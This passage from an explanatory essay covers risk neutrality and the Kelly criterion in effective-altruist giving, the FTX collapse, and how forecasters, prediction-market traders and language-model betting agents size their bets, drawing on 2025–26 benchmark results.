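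Misha Yagudin, a commenter, thought that altruists should probably take the gamble. He estimated that turning it down makes sense only if an extra $15 billion would cut the value of a marginal dollar roughly threefold. (With log utility, a cut of about 2.3-fold is enough.) He doubted it would fall that far, because Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, hadn't changed its standard for global health grants much when its own funds changed substantially, and because he could imagine AI companies using tens of billions. Wiblin didn't consider the question settled. Yagudin also complained that Wiblin's post hadn't looked at actual curves of returns, a fair criticism that also applies to Bankman-Fried's $100 billion. Yagudin put effective altruism's funds at about $60 billion before the collapse and $20 billion after it. With those funds, the most a donor should stake on the 51% bet would be $1.2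 billion before the collapse and $0.4 billion after it.

The debate has since continued in the discussion of *Against Much Financial Risk Tolerance*, where one participant doubted that returns to giving diminish faster than logarithmically but agreed that philanthropists should be fairly conservative about investment risk.

Even a small donor can't always count on other donors' money. Wiblin pointed out that businesses tend to fail together in recessions, so a donor whose bets have gone wrong will often find that other donors have less to give too. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, identified a second source of correlation. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, from December 2022, he sets out the argument that each donor contributes only a tiny share of the total and should therefore maximise expected money. He answers that effective altruists reason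 alike and so make similar decisions, which means that a donor who settles on a policy is partly deciding for the others.

Suppose 100 donors each hold 1% of the pool and stake everything on a double-or-nothing coin flip with a 51% chance of winning. If they bet on separate coins, the pool grows by 2% on average, give or take about ten percentage points. If they all bet on the same coin, they have a 49% chance of losing the whole pool. Under the formula, each donor should stake everything if the others' money is safe, which is true only when they bet on separate coins.

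Wiblin's remaining objection applies whatever the shape of the curve. By the time a donor loses a bet, people have built organisations and careers around the promised money. A foundation that bets its whole endowment and loses can leave them stranded, and so do worse than if it had never existed.

### Whether near-certain ruin refutes the view

Haghani, who ran the coin-betting experiment described earlier, and White object to the choices that Bankman-Fried's preferences lead to. They imagine an investment with a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold payoff and guess that most affluent people would put in between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth, or from about a tenth of the Kelly stake to the full Kelly stake. Someone who maximises expected wealth would invest everything. They add that such a person could go broke without a crypto exchange, because repeatedly buying fairly priced stock options that pay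 off only after a large rise would almost surely ruin them.

They also call indifference to risk a valid personal choice, but a donor's attitude to risk isn't purely personal, since it depends on what the money would buy for other people. They still concede too little to risk-neutral donors, because the near-certainty of going bust doesn't refute someone who has knowingly accepted it in exchange for a minute chance of an enormous gain. Samuelson had made the same point to Kelly's admirers.

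In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin argues that Bankman-Fried was wrong by his own standards. She agrees with Wiblin about diminishing returns, and observes that FTX's own foundation gave to many small, new organisations rather than to one project that could absorb unlimited money. In his best-known example of bold risk-taking, Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that he had started FTX believing it had at most a 20% chance of success. Constantin replies that this didn't require risk neutrality or altruism. She says any ambitious founder would take those odds, since far fewer than one start-up in a thousand grows as large as he hoped FTX would.

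Her argument about Kelly is less successful. She says the rule is best for anybody who wants the most money in the long run and doesn't care about extremely unlikely outcomes. But Bankman-Fried did care about them, so her proviso assumes what she needs to prove. She also attributes the high expected value of all-in betting to scenarios with a probability of zero. A commenter pointed out that outcomes with a total probability of zero add nothing to an expected value. The expected value comes from an improbable but possible unbroken run of wins, as it did for the gambler who staked everything on every tip.

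The correction exposes a problem for Bankman-Fried. If play never stops, destruction has a probability of one and the expected value of the policy is zero. A risk-neutral player has a reason to play each next round, but playing every round is the worst plan available. She does better by fixing any finite number of rounds in advance, and better still by adding one more, so no plan is best. She therefore can't answer Cowen's question by maximizing expected value if "keep on playing" means forever.

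Constantin proposes treating sufficiently improbable events as impossible. Whether and when this stops the game depends on whether the player considers the rounds together or one at a time. With a cutoff of one in a million, someone who plans ahead won't commit to 21 rounds, because the chance of surviving them all is below the cutoff. But someone who decides one round at a time has a 51% chance of surviving each round, so the cutoff never applies.

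A post on the Effective Altruism Forum defended part of Bankman-Fried's view with an invented town. All 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite, each gold coin cures one of them, and a visitor with a single coin can repeatedly bet everything she has on a 51% chance of doubling it. If she plays until she can cure everyone or goes broke, each resident has a 1 in 840 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,024 if she spends the coin at once. Every resident should therefore want her to play, even though she will almost certainly save nobody.

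Commenters pointed out that if she can play as often as she likes and stake only part of her money, a strategy close to Kelly does much better. With coins that divide into hundredths, she would save the whole town more than 94% of the time. The example works only if each bet must be all or nothing or the number of bets is limited. It then shows that near-certain failure isn't always a reason to refuse. The post's author endorsed staking all of an ordinary donor's giving money on a 51% double-or-nothing bet if nobody else would be harmed. He didn't extend this to the funds of the largest donors, because he thought returns diminished faster at that scale than Bankman-Fried believed.

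He rejected the Earth game. Ten rounds give a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths, and he strongly preferred keeping one Earth. He didn't think that creating a life makes up for destroying one, and he thought it monstrous for one person to impose the gamble on everybody else. But he admitted that he would have no objections left if the odds were much better and a worldwide vote favoured playing.

### Multiplying instead of adding

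In posts from November and December 2022, Garrabrant challenges expected value itself, so these are among the few replies that apply to the Earth game. An ordinary expectation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. *The Geometric Expectation* defines an alternative, the geometric expectation, which raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For an even chance of $1 or $100, the ordinary expectation is $50.50 and the geometric one is $10. Kelly betting maximises the geometric expectation of wealth. This is mathematically the same as maximising expected log wealth, but Garrabrant regards it as a different way of averaging over uncertainty, which needs no claim about how much people value money.

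The geometric expectation of the world's total value is zero for any gamble that might leave nothing, so a person who maximizes it turns down Cowen's game. She must also turn down any benefit that comes with a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. If every available action carries some risk of extinction, they all score zero and the rule can't choose between them. Comparing the chances of extinction first could fix this, but then an arbitrarily small reduction in that chance would outweigh everything else.

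Garrabrant's broader version also violates independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. The axiom requires that if a person prefers A to B, she still prefers A when some third outcome might replace either of them with the same probability. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he gives the example of a married couple choosing a city. Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love. They now agree to go to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob has already done well in the other possible futures. Garrabrant thinks this is fair and not a mistake.

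A LessWrong commenter replied that the couple can keep the axiom if they describe the outcomes more fully, since "Atlanta after Bob's chance at the job" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". That seems a good answer to the example, though it lets almost any pattern of choices count as rational. Garrabrant conceded that he had no complete theory and didn't know where the zero point of each scale should come from. His posts show that adding isn't the only way to average over uncertainty, but not that Bankman-Fried was wrong to add.

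### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after it emerged that the exchange had secretly lent billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan recalled testimony that Bankman-Fried would toss a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. Kaplan treated that appetite for risk as a theme of the case. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the 25-year sentence in June 2026 (McGreevy 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*). In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court for a new trial, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

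The coin toss was relevant to Kaplan's judgment of what Bankman-Fried might do next, but it is much less relevant to whether the argument for risk neutrality is sound. The thread and the 80,000 Hours interview were about how a donor should bet her own money, and nothing in them justifies betting the deposits of people who hadn't agreed to it. Wiblin wrote that if the reports were accurate, this was "not just a coin flip that came up tails" but immoral and perhaps criminal. Even an honest bankruptcy wouldn't have shown whether the argument was sound, because someone who repeatedly stakes everything on favourable bets will nearly always go broke, whether or not she is right to do it.

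The collapse is better evidence about what happens when people act on such arguments. The Forum author who defended risk neutrality for small donors was about 80% confident that the crash wouldn't have happened without the attitude to risk of FTX's and Alameda's leaders. People in the thread had treated zero as the worst result for a donor, but FTX's losses fell on its customers and on the organisations that had made plans around its grants.

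## How forecasters and automated traders size bets up to 2026

In Bankman-Fried's example, the bettor knew she had a 10% chance of winning. Forecasters have to estimate their chances, and if they overestimate them, they bet too much. This is the main reason most people who use the Kelly criterion stake less than it prescribes.

Once a forecaster has decided how much money counts as her bankroll, she only has to put her probability and the market price into the Kelly formula to size a bet.

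### When a forecaster is overconfident

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a forecaster believes that the event has a 70% chance. Full Kelly tells her to stake 0.10/0.40, or 25% of her money. If she is right, 100 such bets in a row will typically multiply her money by 8.7. But suppose the true chance is 62%. She has still picked the right side, and every dollar she stakes earns 3.3 cents on average. Her results depend on how much she stakes:

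| Stake | Share of wealth | Growth rate per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 25% | −0.0137 | $0.25 |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | −0.0011 | $0.89 |
| Quarter Kelly | 6.25% | +0.0008 | $1.08 |
| Kelly for the true 62% | 5% | +0.0008 | $1.09 |

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula that explains the losses. If t is the true probability, m the price and p the bettor's probability, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate is

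D(t, m) − D(t, p),

where D is relative entropy, the measure of distance between probabilities that appeared in Kelly's own result. So she makes money only if her probability is closer to the truth than the price is. Here the price is two points off and she is eight points off. Half Kelly amounts to betting on a belief of 65%, which is still three points off. Quarter Kelly amounts to a belief of 62.5%.

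The growth a bettor loses to an error rises with the square of the error. Meister derives this for even-money bets, where staking a share e too much or too little reduces growth by about e²/(8p(1 − p)), with p the chance of winning. (He prints 4 instead of 8, which doubles the loss.) The same rule applies to an error in the probability, since it produces a proportional error in the stake. In the example, the forecaster's eight-point error reduces growth by roughly 16 times as much as a perfectly judged two-point advantage would add.

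### "Never Go Full Kelly"

*Never go full Kelly* (SimonM, 2021), written in February 2021 shortly before the LessWrong exchange about log utility, advises betting less than the Kelly criterion recommends because most people can't stand the swings and don't know their edge. Before the 2020 US election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. Full Kelly would have told a reader who believed FiveThirtyEight to stake 75% of her net worth on Biden. SimonM asks whether she would have been comfortable staking half.

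He offers two rules for deciding how much to cut. The first, from work by Baker and McHale, multiplies the Kelly stake by S²/(1 + S²), where S is the forecaster's edge divided by the uncertainty in her estimate. If she sees a ten-point edge and her estimate has a standard error of ten points, she should bet half Kelly. If the standard error is 20 points, she should bet a fifth. The second rule depends on how much she knows compared with the market. Someone who knows as much as the market, but different things, should bet half Kelly, and someone who knows nothing that the market doesn't should bet nothing. The rules overlap, so applying both may count the same doubt twice.

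Abram Demski objected in the comments that a person with log utility should bet full Kelly on her final probability, however uncertain she feels, as long as her probabilities are calibrated. Calibrated means that events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. SimonM replied that calibration isn't enough, because someone who says 50% every time can be calibrated and still shouldn't bet.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to two equally common kinds of event, one priced at 60 cents and the other at 80. The first kind happens 62% of the time and the second 78%. Her 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, but she loses money on both kinds if she bets full Kelly. She needs to know how often events happen when her forecast is 70% *and* the market price is 60 cents. Demski is right that she should bet full Kelly once she has used that record to revise her probability to 62%, but that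 stake is a fifth of what she would have bet at 70%.

Professionals reached similar conclusions earlier. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who ran a computerised betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, combined his model's probabilities with the public's and used the combined estimates to place fractional Kelly bets. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021), which compares staking methods in horse racing, basketball and football, says Kelly's most limiting assumption is that the bettor knows the true probabilities. Even *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post that defends staking everything on a large and certain edge, restricts the advice to an idealised game.

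### Corrections for real markets

Fees can remove a small edge. On Kalshi, anyone who accepts an existing offer pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) (Arora and Malpani, 2026, *PredictionMarketBench*). At 60 cents that is about 1.7 cents a contract, which the forecaster should add to the price. If she correctly puts the probability at 62%, the fee reduces her Kelly stake from 5% of her money to 0.8%. She can pay only a quarter of the fee by posting her own offer and waiting, but nobody may accept it, and people are most likely to accept it when news has just made it a bad bet for her. The gap between buying and selling prices is a further cost, often 2 to 5 cents (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Arena*).

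The formula also assumes a fixed price, but a large order pushes the price up. Suppose a forecaster with $1,000 thinks an event has a 70% chance, and other traders offer 100 contracts at 60 cents, 100 at 61, 100 at 62, and so on. If every contract cost 60 cents, she would spend $250. With these offers, she maximises her expected log wealth by spending about $184, and she stops buying at 63 cents. She would still expect a profit on another contract at that price, but not enough to justify the extra risk.

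On Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana, an automated market maker sets prices by formula and raises them as people buy. Manifolio, a free calculator for Manifold users, accounts for these price increases but ignores limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a stated price. *bot guide simple* (2024), a guide to writing trading programs for Manifold, points out that users who take those offers into account can get more profit or less risk.

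A trader's money may be locked up for months. Meister notes that the exchange keeps the full price of a contract until the question is resolved. If the exchange pays no interest and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, a 60-cent contract that resolves in a year effectively costs 62.4 cents, and a true probability of 62% no longer justifies buying it. *A tool to find your underperforming Manifold positions and free up capital* compares positions with Manifold's loan rate of about 10.9% a year and recommends selling any that would return less even if they won. This test is lenient because some of the positions will lose.

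Open bets are riskier when they depend on the same thing. If two 60-cent contracts always resolve the same way and a forecaster puts 25% of her money into each, she has staked 50% on one event. Repeatedly betting this way will shrink her wealth in the long run, even if her 70% estimate is exactly right. She should put 12.5% into each, or about 24% if the two events are independent. Manifolio simulates a user's other open bets but treats them as independent, so it recommends betting too much when they tend to win and lose together.

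She also has to forecast how the exchange will settle the question. Meister mentions that exchanges used different rules for the 2024 US election, and that some required particular television networks to declare a winner. If she gives an event a 70% chance but thinks there is a 5% chance the exchange would rule No even if it happened, her probability of being paid is 66.5% and her Kelly stake falls from 25% to 16%. Two contracts on different exchanges that seem to offset each other can both lose if their rules differ.

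Wealth is hard to define when betting play money. Manifold users can get more mana by creating markets or buying it, so a user's balance understates what she has to bet with, and losing it all need not stop her from betting. Someone who mainly wants to top a leaderboard may have good reason to bet more than the Kelly amount. Fees take a larger share of automated traders' small bets, because the site charges them 0.25 mana per trade, which is 2.5% of a 10-mana stake.

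### What people do

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, removed most of these complications in the coin experiment described earlier, in which 28% of the players went bust and only 21% reached the $250 cap. The players bet real money and knew the odds, but they learned the size of the cap only when a winning bet would reach it. (Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with less than $2 as bust, and anyone with at least $200 as having reached the cap.)

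The players staked 15% of their money on average, somewhat less than the Kelly stake of 20%. But their stakes were erratic, and some players raised them after losing. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who staked a steady 10% on heads reached the cap about as often as a full Kelly bettor, and even one who staked 40%, twice the Kelly stake, reached it about 70% of the time. So inconsistency and all-in bets probably did more harm than a steady but excessive stake would have. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did badly.

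Evidence about prediction-market traders is thinner and comes mostly from a few traders' own accounts. Manifolio is *a tool for making well sized kelly optimal bets on manifold*, and its creator admits in his funding proposal that he sometimes skipped a bet or staked a token amount because working out the right size was too much trouble. *Never Go Full Kelly* quotes the trader and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that if FiveThirtyEight gave a candidate 90% and the market 62%, he would settle on about 80%. Someone who believed FiveThirtyEight completely would place the same bet by staking 64% of the Kelly fraction.

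Records of trades on Polymarket and Kalshi can't show how closely traders follow Kelly, because the records don't include how much money traders had or what they believed.

### Language models with a bankroll

Researchers have more complete records for language models, which four groups tested as bettors in 2025 and 2026. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts on 1,367 Kalshi events and calculated what a simple betting rule would have earned. Arora and Malpani replayed four past Kalshi events, and Zhang and colleagues let models trade live. Grady and colleagues had models bet through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds.

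| Test | Models | Money | Sizing rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 23 versions, including GPT-5 | $1 per market, simulated | Same stake every time | GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar |
| Arora and Malpani | GPT-4.1 nano | $1,000 per event, simulated | Model's choice; prompt advised at most 20% in one position | −2.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | $10,000 each, real | Model's choice, up to 15% per market | −16.0% to −30.8% on Kalshi |
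| Grady and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | £100,000 per run, simulated | Model's choice, with the goal of long-run growth | −7.9% to −89.6% on average |

Grady and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether forecasts or stakes caused the losses. On the bets they placed, all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the bookmakers. For GPT-5.4, which did best financially, the gap in log loss was 0.016 per bet. A full Kelly bettor with that gap would lose about 84% of her money over GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets, even at fair odds. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9%, so its small stakes limited the damage from its poor forecasts. In one run it cut its bets to pennies after concluding that it had no edge.

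Other models made their results worse by sizing their bets badly. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct fractional Kelly function, failed to call it, and later accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. Six runs ended in bankruptcy.

The task was hard because the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3% and each model had to bet at least a token amount on every matchday. A person with two years' experience modelling football made 5.1% on just 39 bets, though the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by their own probabilities.

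Zhang and colleagues also blame inaccurate forecasts for most of the losses in their test. They note, as part of their evidence, that only 15% to 52% of settled positions made money. That is a weak measure, because someone who buys at 15 cents needs to win only 15% of the time to break even. The model that finished first on Kalshi won 31% of its settled positions, while the runner-up won 52%. The size of the bets also mattered, as the runner-up lost 9% of its account in one session when several related positions lost money together. On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over a month, but one of them never traded.

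Arora and Malpani's result is weaker evidence, because they tested a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on only four events and didn't record its probabilities. The model did trade far more than an agent that bet at random, which lost only 0.13%. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls gained 1.67%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event.

Outside prediction markets, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two fleets of trading agents for six months and finds both problems. The agents couldn't predict which way prices would move, and a slider fixed how much they borrowed to trade even as volatility varied 5.7-fold. All these results are for models released by early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

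### Why profit and accuracy can disagree

In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 forecast slightly better than the market, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better. GPT-5's bets nevertheless lost nearly 6 cents per dollar. The betting rule put a full dollar on every market, even where GPT-5's forecast was close to the price. A dollar also buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but barely one at 95 cents, so a few longshots could dominate the total.

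Yang and colleagues also give an example in which the less accurate forecaster earns more. An event has a 60% chance of happening, and a Yes or No contract on it costs 50 cents. Forecaster A puts the chance at 45%, and B puts it at 90%. A is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score and log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). But A buys No and loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while B buys Yes and makes an average of 10 cents.

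If they both bet full Kelly, the ranking reverses. B stakes 80% of her money and loses 0.29 per bet in log wealth, while A loses 0.025. In general, without fees, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate is her average log score minus that of the price. Forecasters who bet full Kelly on the same questions at the same prices therefore finish in the order of their log scores. They may not finish in that order if they use any other staking rule or trade at different times. Someone who copies the market price can have an excellent log score but will make no money.

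### Learning one's own Kelly fraction

A forecaster can use the same link between log score and wealth to decide how much to trust herself. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that she treat herself and the market as two experts, each with a starting weight of one half. After each question, she multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Her own weight is the fraction of the Kelly stake she bets next time.

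The overconfident forecaster says 70% when the price is 60 cents. She starts by betting 50% of the full Kelly amount. One Yes raises that fraction to 54%, and one No lowers it to 43%. After 100 bets with 62 wins, the fraction is down to 20%, and she has 63 cents left of each dollar she started with. Betting full Kelly would have left her with 25 cents.

The method is equivalent to keeping half her money in cash, betting full Kelly with the rest, and never moving money between the two. So she can't lose more than half her money, and she always finishes with at least half of what full Kelly would have given her.

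However, the method finds the better of the two experts, and a mixture of them may do better. In this example the fraction keeps falling towards zero, although betting a fifth of the Kelly stake would make money. She could fix this by dividing her money equally at the start among several fractions, such as zero, a quarter, a half and full Kelly. She would then always end with at least a quarter of what she would have had if she had put all her money on the best of the four.

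A forecaster can't learn much from a short record, whatever method she uses. She needs about 150 bets to distinguish a true win rate of 62% from the 70% she believed, using a gap of two standard errors as the test. She needs about 2,400 to distinguish 62% from the market's 60%, and so know she has an edge.
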